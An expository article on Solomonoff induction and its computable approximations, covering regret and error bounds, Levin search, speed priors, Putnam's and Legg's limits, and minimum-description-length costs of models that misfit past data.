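# Prediction by Agents with Limited Computation: Approximate Models, Discarded Information and Fit to Past Data

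## Solomonoff induction and its guarantee

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. Ray Solomonoff laid out the basic idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and averages the programs' forecasts, giving short programs more weight than long ones. Many theorists regard it as the ideal of prediction because its accuracy is guaranteed for an enormous range of data sources. However, no computer can run it, so agents need another way to predict.

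Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that the methods that work in practice don't look much like the ideal of Solomonoff induction. People fit curves, smooth their data, filter some of it out as noise and rely on models that get part of the past wrong. To judge whether the ideal supports these methods, we first need to know what its guarantee says and where it comes from. The mathematics is short, and most of it concerns weighted averages in general, not programs.

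### Forecasts and their losses

The setting is sequence prediction, in which symbols arrive one at a time and, before each one, a forecaster gives a probability to every symbol that might come next. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restricts the symbols to 0 and 1, which loses little generality, since bits can encode almost any data.

Log loss, the usual penalty for a forecast, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit whichever symbol appears. A forecast of 9/10 has a loss of 0.15 bits if the favoured symbol appears and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. The product of the probabilities that a forecaster gives to each symbol in turn is the probability that the forecaster gives to the whole sequence. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of that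 probability.

Even a perfect forecaster has some log loss when the source is random. Suppose a coin lands 0 three times out of four. A forecaster who knows this has an average log loss of 0.81 bits per toss, while one who gives each side a probability of 1/2 loses exactly 1 bit per toss. The difference of 0.19 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the second forecast from the truth. KL divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true.

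### Averaging over models

A Bayesian mixture takes a list of models, gives each a positive prior weight so that the weights sum to at most 1, and sets the probability of a sequence x to the weighted average of the models' probabilities:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's probability for the next symbol is its probability for the sequence with that symbol added, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. This is a weighted average of the models' forecasts. After each symbol, each model's weight is multiplied by the probability the model gave to that symbol.

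Three models illustrate this: "fair coin" with weight 1/2, "always 0" with weight 1/4, and "alternating 0101…" with weight 1/8. The weights need not sum to 1, because the forecast depends only on their proportions. Suppose the data are 0000.

| Data so far | Fair coin | Always 0 | Alternating | Forecast of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/7 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/5 |
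| 00 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 000 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 9/10 |
| 0000 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0 | 17/18 |

The predicted probability of a 0 falls after the first symbol, because the alternating model fits that symbol as well as "always 0" does but predicts a 1 next. The second 0 rules out the alternating model. After four zeros, "always 0" has weight 8/32 and "fair coin" has 1/32, which are 8/9 and 1/9 of the total. The predicted probability of a fifth 0 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

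Averaging over models can produce far fewer errors than following the first model on the list that has not yet failed. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, compares the two policies for models that make definite predictions of 0 or 1. If the true model is in place m, a forecaster who follows the first surviving model can make m − 1 errors before reaching it. If the forecaster instead takes a majority vote among the surviving models, every wrong vote eliminates at least half of them. For a list of a million models that includes the true one, the majority vote therefore errs at most 19 times, while following the first survivor can produce 999,999 errors.

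### The regret bound

The central fact about mixtures takes two lines to prove. All the terms in the average are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of model i. The mixture's excess loss over a model, called its regret, is therefore at most the negative logarithm of that model's prior weight. This bound holds for every model on the list and every sequence of any length, with no assumption about where the data came from.

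The toy example illustrates the bound. "Always 0" has no loss on 0000, and its weight of 1/4 means the mixture can lose at most 2 bits more. The mixture actually loses 1.64 bits, and its loss stays below 1.81 bits however many zeros follow. If the fifth symbol is a 1, the mixture loses 4.17 bits on that symbol, because it gave it a probability of only 1/18. Its total loss on 00001 is then 5.81 bits. "Fair coin", the only model still consistent with the sequence, loses 5 bits. The mixture therefore loses 0.81 bits more than the coin, within the 1 bit that the coin's weight of 1/2 allows. The gap is small because the mixture lost 2.36 fewer bits than the coin on the four zeros, which offsets most of the 3.17 extra bits it lost on the 1.

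### From three models to all of them

A mixture is only guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the models on its list, which is a reason to make the list as long as possible. Solomonoff's list contains every computable model. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, written K. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer produce it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can generate it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. For a model μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities.

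Each model gets a prior weight of 2^−K, so that one extra bit of program halves the weight and ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. (The toy weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would belong to models of one, two and three bits.) The programs obey a rule that no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. The result is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = sum over all models ν of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

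Some programs print the data so far and then run forever without printing anything more, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that no algorithm can filter such cases out. The probabilities of a 0 and of a 1 therefore add up to less than one, which makes the mixture a "semimeasure" rather than a proper probability distribution. Forecasters normalise it by dividing both numbers by their sum. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes explicit that normalising never lowers the probability of any sequence, so the normalised version predicts just as well. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff reports a 2008 result that the expected missing probability, summed over all steps, is at most 0.69 times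 the complexity of the source.

If each computable model is given weight 2^−K, where K is the model's complexity in bits, then the universal mixture's total log loss exceeds that model's by at most K bits. This is the regret bound. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a compact modern derivation and illustrates the bound with a machine that prints only zeros. On a sequence of zeros, that machine has no loss, while the universal mixture has some loss, but no more than the machine's complexity.

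### Solomonoff's error bound

Regret compares one forecaster with another, whereas a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978 compares the mixture with the true probabilities. Suppose a random source generates the data and a k-bit program computes the source's probabilities. At each step, square the difference between the mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability. *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* states that the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is at most ½ k ln 2, or about 0.35k.

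Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the full derivation of the bound from the regret bound, which takes two steps. The true source is one of the models in the mixture, so the mixture's excess log loss over it is at most k bits. Averaged over the sequences that the source might generate, this excess is the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps. By a standard inequality, the squared error at any step is at most 0.35 times the KL divergence at that step, in bits. (For the coin that lands 0 three times out of four, a forecast of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.0625, and 0.35 times its KL divergence is 0.065.) Adding up the steps gives 0.35k. Hutter's later survey gives 0.69k because it counts the error on both symbols, which doubles the sum in the binary case. The exact statements also include a small constant, which depends on the choice of computer and not on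 the data.

The theorem is strong because its bound does not depend on the length of the sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total squared error is at most about 347. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 35,000, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a trillion. For a k-bit program, the expected average squared error over n forecasts is at most 0.35k/n. The theorem does not specify when the bad forecasts will occur.

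The theorem bounds the sum of the squared errors, which can be finite even when the errors themselves add up without limit, as with errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It therefore leaves open whether an agent that acts on even the smallest differences between forecast probabilities would go wrong infinitely often. Hutter partly answered this question by bounding the number of wrong guesses. If a computable rule fixes every symbol, the expected number of wrong guesses by the mixture is finite. If the source is noisy, even a forecaster who knows it keeps guessing wrong, and the mixture does somewhat worse. If the informed forecaster makes E expected wrong guesses, the mixture makes fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is about 0.69k. With k = 1,000 again and E equal to a million, the excess is at most about 38,000, or just under 4%.

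Hutter argues in his survey that no other choice of weights would improve the bounds significantly and that, by a counting argument, errors in proportion to k are unavoidable for most sources.

### What the guarantee assumes

The error bound requires a computable source, meaning that some program can calculate the probabilities of the data. It requires very little else, so the source may change its behaviour over time, depend on the entire past, and be impossible to identify even from unlimited data. Hutter remarks that the computable distributions include all of today's valid physical theories. Sterkenburg more cautiously calls computability an assumption like any other, general but hard to evaluate, since nobody knows whether it holds in nature.

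Someone who distrusts the assumption can still rely on the regret bound, which holds on every sequence, computable or not. Any forecasting method that people could build is computable, so the universal mixture does nearly as well as the best such method on any data. Sterkenburg finds this reading attractive but flawed, because no one could build the mixture itself.

The guarantee requires only that the observations follow computable probabilities, although informal accounts often suggest that it also assumes determinism. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, Manfred's companion essay, explains the guarantee by imagining that the universe is a large but finite computer, with one "true program" behind the observations. A commenter objected that no finite program seems to generate the output of a quantum random number generator. Another correctly replied that computable probabilities are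 enough. For a fair coin, a very short program can output a probability of 1/2 for every toss, even though no short program prints the particular tosses.

The number k depends on the computer, or programming language, used to measure program length. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. In a perverse language the program for "always 0" might take 1,000 bits, and the regret bound would then permit 1,000 bits of loss on a row of zeros. Young notes that a poor choice of machine can make the bounds arbitrarily bad. Solomonoff considered the dependence useful because a forecaster can put prior knowledge into the choice of language: if the relevant concepts have short descriptions in it, k is small and learning is fast. The choice matters for an agent with limited data because a bound of 0.35k is uninformative until the data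 run well past k symbols.

The complexity k also measures the whole source, including the parts that the agent doesn't care about. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) give the example of a stream of film files, each followed by a label that marks it as black-and-white or colour. The labelling rule is simple, but the process that generates realistic films is complex, so k is huge and Solomonoff's bound is of no help for the labels alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the squared errors on the labels still have a finite sum. If an m-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, that sum grows only a little faster than m³, however complex the films are. For arbitrary computable patterns, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. They also found that the sum of unsquared errors on the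 predictable symbols can grow without limit, though slowly. The universal mixture therefore learns a simple regularity inside a complicated stream, but with a weaker guarantee than it has for the whole stream.

### Must a program reproduce the data exactly?

A hypothesis can count in Solomonoff induction without getting every past bit right. The universal mixture above, for example, contains "fair coin", which doesn't predict any particular bit but stays in the mixture whatever the data. Both of Manfred's essays, like many introductions, describe the method as a search for programs that "exactly output your data so far", followed by a weighted average over the programs that pass. This description is correct for one formulation of the method, but it can make readers think that hypotheses like "fair coin" are excluded.

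The two descriptions agree because each program for a general-purpose computer consists of a header, which names a machine, and a body, which that machine reads as its input. For example, one machine reads its body two bits at a time and prints a 1 if both bits are 1, and a 0 otherwise. Of the 256 possible eight-bit bodies, 27 make it print 0010. Each of these 27 programs is deterministic and reproduces the data exactly. Together they hold 27/256 of the weight that comes with the header, which is also the probability of 0010 under a coin that lands 0 three times out of four. When every possible pair of bits is added to these bodies, three quarters of the extended programs print a 0 next, so the deterministic programs that share this header together make the same predictions as the biased coin.

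The same sorting works for every header, so a weighted sum over deterministic programs is also a weighted sum over probability distributions (strictly, over semimeasures). Theorists had long known that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that they define exactly the same set of predictors. Every sum over programs is a mixture over distributions with suitable weights, and every such mixture is the sum over programs for some computer.

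A commenter on Manfred's companion essay worried that the shortest working hypothesis would keep growing as random bits came in. It does grow if a hypothesis is a single deterministic program, because the program has to contain those bits, but a hypothesis that is a probability distribution can stay the same length. With unlimited computation, the choice between these definitions makes no difference to the forecasts. It does matter for an agent that can run only a limited number of short programs, because that agent will never reach the long programs that contain the random bits.

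## Why a scaled-down version of the ideal predictor fails

The obvious way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to limit the length and running time of the programs it uses. The limited predictor runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps, keeps those whose output begins with the data so far, and averages their forecasts, giving short programs more weight as before. Because both limits are finite, the procedure always ends. As l and t grow, its forecasts approach those of the universal mixture.

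Running every program up to a given length is feasible only for very short lengths. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 possible programs of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them for a single step, and each bit added to the maximum length would double that time.

### Fifty years of stock prices

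Manfred imagines running this procedure on the largest supercomputer with the last 50 years of stock prices as input. It would run out of time before it found any useful program that reproduced them. To see why, suppose the data record only whether the market rose or fell each day. At about 252 trading days a year, 50 years of data is about 12,600 bits.

There are 2^12,600 possible records of this length but fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and each program reproduces at most one record. The chance that any of these programs reproduces a random record is therefore below 2^−12,499. Allowing longer programs hardly helps, because fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record. If the daily moves are nearly random, the search has to reach programs of nearly 12,600 bits before any fits. Most programs that fit at that length simply contain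 the record and can print anything afterwards, so about as many would predict a rise tomorrow as a fall.

The search also fails when the market is slightly predictable. Suppose a simple rule gets the direction right on 55% of days, which would be very valuable to a trader. Correcting the rule's mistakes still takes about 0.993 bits per day, so a program that uses the rule to reproduce the whole record needs about 12,500 bits, plus the length of the rule. The rule alone might take only 100 bits, but the search rejects it for getting 45% of the days wrong. (A short program could also have generated prices that merely look random, but finding it might be just as hard.)

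Manfred considers a workaround in which an agent that can't compute Solomonoff's forecast treats it as an unknown quantity and averages over its possible values. This is a case of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it lacks the time to work out. The methods available in 2015 for handling it relied on proving that certain outputs were impossible. For a complicated question, the agent would have to search through a vast number of proofs about programs, and it would again run out of time.

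### Levin search

A fixed time limit gives a 10-bit program and a 100-bit program the same number of steps, and it discards any program that exceeds the limit by even one step. A better search would weigh a program's length against its speed, because neither is a good criterion by itself.

Judging programs by speed alone favours lookup tables, which store the data and copy them out. A program needs at least one step for each symbol it prints, and a lookup table comes close to this minimum, so no program that computes the data from a rule can be much faster. But the table for the stock record is 12,600 bits long, and nothing in it helps predict what happens the next day.

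An agent that chose programs by length alone could wait for ever for one that never finishes. For example, a few lines of code can try every possible proof of a conjecture in turn, and they will run for ever if no proof exists. No algorithm can determine whether any given program will stop, so no computable formula can give a time limit long enough for every program of length l that eventually stops.

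Levin search combines the two criteria. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces it with two algorithms for the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them and finish in at most twice the time the faster one would take alone. Levin search extends this to all programs, giving each program of L bits a fraction 2^−L of the computing time.

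The search can proceed in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is its length in bits. In phase 10, for example, a 1-bit program runs for 512 steps, a 5-bit program for 32 and a 10-bit program for one. Phase 11 restarts these programs, doubles their steps and adds the 11-bit programs. Restarting wastes little time, since each phase takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.

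A program of L bits that needs T steps finishes in phase L + log₂ T, rounded up. Adding one bit to its length therefore delays it by one phase, and so does doubling its running time. The lookup table for the stock record finishes around phase 12,614. A 100-bit program that reproduced the record in a trillion steps would finish in phase 140, so Levin search would find it long before the table.

Even so, the search would take far too long. To find a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, it must complete 30 phases, or about 62 billion steps. A 100-bit program with the same running time takes 110 phases, which would take the computer above about 9 billion years. The total time is proportional to the program's running time, but the constant of proportionality is at least 2^L. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this constant as the obstacle to practical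 use.

Levin search also needs a fast way to check each answer, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out. A forecaster can quickly check whether a program reproduces past data, but not whether it will predict future data correctly. The search also stops at the first program that passes, whereas Solomonoff induction's guarantee comes from averaging over many programs.

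### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin search into a mixture by giving less prior weight to slow programs as well as to long ones. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) derives this "speed prior" from a postulate: the total prior probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. A random procedure called GUESS generates data with the right probabilities:

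1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a limit of 2^i steps.
2. Start a general-purpose computer. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and halve the limit.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the limit.

The speed prior of a sequence is the probability that the output begins with that sequence. It penalizes program length twice, because each extra bit requires another coin toss to come up right and also halves the time allotted to the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program of L bits and T steps contributes about 2^(−2L)/T. They proposed a variant that removes the double penalty by giving the program a weight of 2^(−L)/T.

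| Program | Universal mixture | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 2^20 steps | 2^−20 | 2^−60 | 2^−40 |
| 30 bits, 2^10 steps | 2^−30 | 2^−70 | 2^−40 |

In the variant, running a thousand times faster exactly makes up for ten extra bits of program length. In the other two columns, the shorter program has about a thousand times the weight of the longer one.

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. The bounds apply to sources that a program can handle in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. On any such source, noisy or not, the variant's expected excess log loss over n symbols grows at most in proportion to log n, while the universal mixture's stays below a fixed number of bits. If the source is deterministic, both the variant and Schmidhuber's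 prior make at most on the order of log n errors. For noisy sources, the proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because of the double penalty on length, and Filan and colleagues suspect that the excess-loss bound is also false for that prior.

Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal mixture, but computing them is too slow to be practical. Filan and colleagues' method for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, on the order of 2^25,200 steps for a random record of 12,600 bits. For the variant, which has the better guarantee, the time is doubly exponential. If a fast program generated the data, these times fall to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for the variant. No method can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all data.

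*Learning with Simulators* (2026) connects this difficulty to cryptography. Much of modern encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Roughly, if such functions exist, no efficient method can compute the probabilities of a time-limited universal mixture. The paper's method avoids the problem by drawing approximate samples from the mixture without computing its probabilities.

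### No computable predictor learns every computable sequence

Faster hardware would make the computational demands easier to meet, but there is also a limit that no hardware can remove. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this limit in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Each symbol in the sequence is 1 if the predictor, given the previous symbols, assigns 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never assigns the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. A program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

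For example, the three-model mixture from the previous section first gives a 1 a probability of 2/7, so the sequence starts with a 1. This rules out "always 0" and "alternating" and leaves only "fair coin", which gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 from then on, so the rest of the sequence is all zeros. The mixture will still predict 1/2 after a million zeros, although the pattern is obvious by then.

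Adding "a 1 followed by zeros" to the list would fix this failure, but the new mixture would fail on a different sequence. Randomising the forecasts doesn't help either, because one can still build a sequence that defeats the predictor by always choosing the symbol it is less likely to guess (Legg 2006, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*).

Filan and colleagues applied the same argument under time limits to show that no polynomial-time method can approximate a speed prior. If such a method existed, a sequence built to make it err at every step could also be computed in polynomial time. But their bounds guarantee few errors on such a sequence, so no such method exists.

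The universal mixture escapes Putnam's argument only because it is incomputable. A program can approach its forecasts by running longer and longer, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* compares this to an "anytime algorithm", which has a provisional answer ready whenever the user stops it. But the user can't tell how close that answer is to the right one. Sterkenburg adds that a forecaster must stop at some point to issue a forecast. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it, but without such a rule nobody can carry out the procedure.

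### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Legg proved that an agent needs a complex predictor even if it only aims to learn every simple sequence. In his setting, a predictor guesses each symbol outright and learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every predictor therefore fails to learn the sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of its guess. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to do the opposite. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, the sequence it fails to learn must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n bits.

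A predictor slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. Legg's construction stores the number of these programs that print forever. At each step, it runs all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then uses one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. The predictor needs the stored number to determine when to stop waiting, but no general algorithm can compute that number. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and can learn every computable sequence, whereas a computable method has to give up one of these advantages.

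The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. For all the others, Legg describes a simple predictor, a version of the limited search at the start of this section with limits that grow with the data. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data. It eventually learns any sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. So for sequences that an agent could plausibly meet, the obstacle to the limited search is the amount of computation it needs, not the complexity theorem. However, Legg notes that a similar theorem holds for measures of complexity that include computing time.

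He also found that any consistent formal system has a complexity limit, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. For any level of complexity above this limit, no one can use the system to prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Such predictors exist, but people would have to find them by experiment and could not prove their full power.

### Convergence or computability

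*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that, because of these limits, the two parts of a common defence of Solomonoff induction don't work together. Critics object that its forecasts depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and that nobody can compute them. Defenders answer the first by saying that the differences between languages fade as data accumulate, and the second by saying that computable approximations exist.

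Two universal priors based on different languages converge because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Any event with zero probability under one therefore has zero probability under the other. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the difference between their predictions shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data.

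Computable approximations can differ on which sequences are possible. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and another may give that same sequence positive probability. For example, suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, while another gives equal prior probability to "fair coin" and "always 0". After ten zeros, the second agent is more than 99.9% sure that zeros will continue forever, while the first still gives this probability zero. More zeros widen the gap. Neth cites a general 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one agent gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

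Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that some computable patterns never occur, the kind of assumption Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. One could also reply that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximation is just a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have incomputable probabilities, since it can apparently represent and act on only computable ones.

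The dilemma means that two sensible approximations are not guaranteed to agree, though they still might. The regret bound also holds, because it applies to any list of models. But a computable mixture's list is not guaranteed to contain every pattern a computer could produce, so we can no longer claim that the choice of list doesn't matter in the long run.

### Is the ideal still a useful guide?

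Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction, an ideal that practical methods could approach even if none could reach it. Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal describes or guides practice. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language and limits on length and time, so we learn almost nothing about a method from being told that it approximates the ideal.

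Sterkenburg also finds that the ideal offers designers little guidance. It doesn't specify which of the infinitely many universal mixtures to approximate, or which approximations do better on limited data. The ideal is distinctive because it learns every computable pattern, but no approximation does this, however much computing power it uses. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to examine the assumptions built into their own method and ask which data they suit.

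Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the strongest reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They agree that every learner needs some preference among hypotheses before it sees any data. Experience can't supply the first one, because learning from experience already requires a preference. They propose preferring whatever is easy to specify from the agent's "information vantage point", which includes everything the agent already has access to. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can specify it with a one-line command. They therefore measure program length on a computer that can consult all this information.

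For Solomonoff induction on such a computer, Ebtekar and colleagues prove a regret bound against every other predictor. Another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data, such as tomorrow's stock prices. This largely settles which mixture to approximate, because the agent's existing information determines the choice. It also makes it harder to pick a language after the fact so that a favourite method counts as an approximation.

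The reply answers Sterkenburg's complaint about limited resources less well. Ebtekar and colleagues present their predictor as the optimum in the limit of infinite computation, and their theorem doesn't rank the methods that an agent with limited computation can run. They cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal, but a rough approximation doesn't necessarily have the ideal's guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor can be close to the universal mixture on average, yet have a total error on a particular source that grows exponentially with the source's complexity.

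## Scoring a model by its length plus its errors

The limited search of the previous section rejects every program that gets even one past bit wrong. Manfred got around this by attaching to an inaccurate model a list of its errors. The combined program runs the model and flips every bit on the list, which reproduces the data exactly. The universal mixture contains all such programs, so it already gives weight to models that get some of the past wrong, and the amount depends on how many bits the list takes. Manfred later noted that professionals had largely covered this already, in work on "minimum message length" and on learning simple rules.

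### How many bits the corrections take

Suppose the data are N = 1,000,000 bits and a model gets a fraction p = 0.01 of them wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. Naming one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so a plain list of the errors takes about 199,000. Manfred shortened the list by cutting the data into chunks of L bits and giving each error's position within its chunk, which takes only log L bits. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) The program also has to know how many errors each chunk contains. Manfred allowed log(pL) bits for this, where pL is the average number per chunk, and arrived at a total of at most

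(N/L)·log(pL) + N·p·log L

Chunks of 100 bits contain one error each on average, and the first term is zero. The second term is 10,000 × 6.64, or about 66,400 bits.

This can't be an upper bound, because there are too many ways to place the errors. Ten thousand errors can fall among a million positions in about 2^80,785 ways, and lists of 66,400 bits can tell apart only 2^66,400 of them. For long data, the least that any code can take on typical patterns of errors is about N·H(p) bits, where

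H(p) = p·log(1/p) + (1−p)·log(1/(1−p))

is the entropy of a single error-or-not event. For p = 0.01 it is 0.0808 bits, so the corrections need about 80,800 bits.

The first term of the formula is wrong. If chunks average one error each and the errors fall at random, about 37% of the chunks have none, 37% have one and the rest have more. The program needs bits to tell these cases apart, but the formula doesn't count them. The problem is obvious with chunks of 10 bits, for which the formula gives a total of minus 299,000.

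A count between 0 and L takes log(L+1) bits if all counts get codes of the same length. With this repair, chunks of about 500 bits give the shortest total. There are then 2,000 counts and 10,000 positions, each taking just under 9 bits, for a total of about 107,600 bits. This code works, but it uses a third more bits than the entropy limit. It uses 9 bits for counts that nearly always lie between 1 and 10, and it records an order for the errors in each chunk, although that order carries no information.

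Numbering the patterns avoids both kinds of waste. The program uses 20 bits to give the total number of errors, then 80,785 bits to give the actual pattern's position in a standard list of all patterns with that many errors. The total is about 80,800 bits. Correcting the formula therefore doesn't change Manfred's main point that an inaccurate model plus its corrections is an exact program and can be far shorter than the data.

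### What one error costs

We can get the same total more simply by making the model probabilistic, giving probability 1−p to the symbol it predicts and p to the other. With p = 0.01, each correct prediction has a log loss of 0.0145 bits and each wrong one 6.64 bits, which again adds up to about 80,800 bits over the million symbols.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show how to convert any computable probabilistic model into an exact program using arithmetic coding. Arithmetic coding lists all sequences of the same length as the data in alphabetical order and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each sequence. Each slice is as wide as the probability the model gives to its sequence. A binary fraction inside a slice identifies the sequence, and wider slices need fewer digits. For a coin that lands 0 three times out of four, the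 slice for 0000 runs from 0 to 81/256, and the digits 00 identify it. The slice for 0010 runs from 108/256 to 135/256 and needs four digits, 0111. The number of digits is roughly the model's log loss on the data, so a K-bit model with a log loss of B bits becomes an exact program of about K + B bits.

Now consider the next symbol. If the model turns out right, the exact program grows by log(1/(1−p)) bits, and if it turns out wrong, by log(1/p) bits. An error therefore costs

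log(1/p) − log(1/(1−p)) = log((1−p)/p)

bits more than a correct prediction. For p = 0.01 this is log 99, or 6.63 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the continuation in which the model is right has 99 times the weight of the one in which it is wrong. The forecast probability of an error is 1 in 100, exactly the rate at which the model has erred so far.

Nobody has to know p in advance. If the program gives the number of errors and then the index of the error pattern, the forecast probability of another error is (errors + 1)/(symbols + 2), which is 10,001/1,000,002 in the example.

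Manfred left open whether the best chunk length would make the mixture reflect a model's accuracy correctly. It wouldn't if the repaired chunk code were the only one available. Each error takes log 500 bits in that code, so the odds would be 500 to 1 and the forecast error rate 0.2%, a fifth of the real rate. But the programs that number the patterns are about 26,800 bits shorter, which gives them 2^26,800 times the weight, so the mixture's forecasts follow theirs.

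These well-calibrated odds come from adding up many programs. The shortest exact program, used alone, can forecast worse than the model inside it. Manoj and Srebro proved this in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) for programs that learn to label examples, such as photographs, from a training set with some wrong labels. Storing every photograph that the model gets wrong would take far too many bits. A shorter program can generate random-looking corrections from a "seed", a string of bits that determines them all. For m examples, random corrections at rate p match the required ones with probability about 2^(−m·H(p)), so some seed of about m·H(p) bits produces the right corrections.

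The program keeps making corrections on new photographs, but they are now arbitrary. It errs when the model is wrong and the program doesn't correct it, or when the model is right and the program changes its answer. If the wrong labels are random noise, each of these cases has probability p(1−p), so the error rate approaches 2p(1−p). For example, if the model errs on 10% of examples, the exact program that contains it errs on about 18%. A forecaster can avoid the extra errors by using the model without the corrections, or by averaging over all the seeds that fit, as the mixture does.

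### The longest model worth having

A program can always store the data as they are, which takes about N bits. A model is useful only if its own length plus its corrections come to less, which requires

length of the model < N·(1 − H(p))

Manfred gave the same test with the faulty formula in place of N·H(p). A commenter on the essay put the principle in words: a model should compress the data. For a million bits, the test gives these limits:

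| Error rate | Bits for corrections | Longest useful model, in bits | Extra cost of one error, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,800 | 919,200 | 6.63 |
| 10% | 469,000 | 531,000 | 3.17 |
| 25% | 811,300 | 188,700 | 1.58 |
| 40% | 971,000 | 29,000 | 0.58 |
| 49% | 999,700 | 289 | 0.06 |

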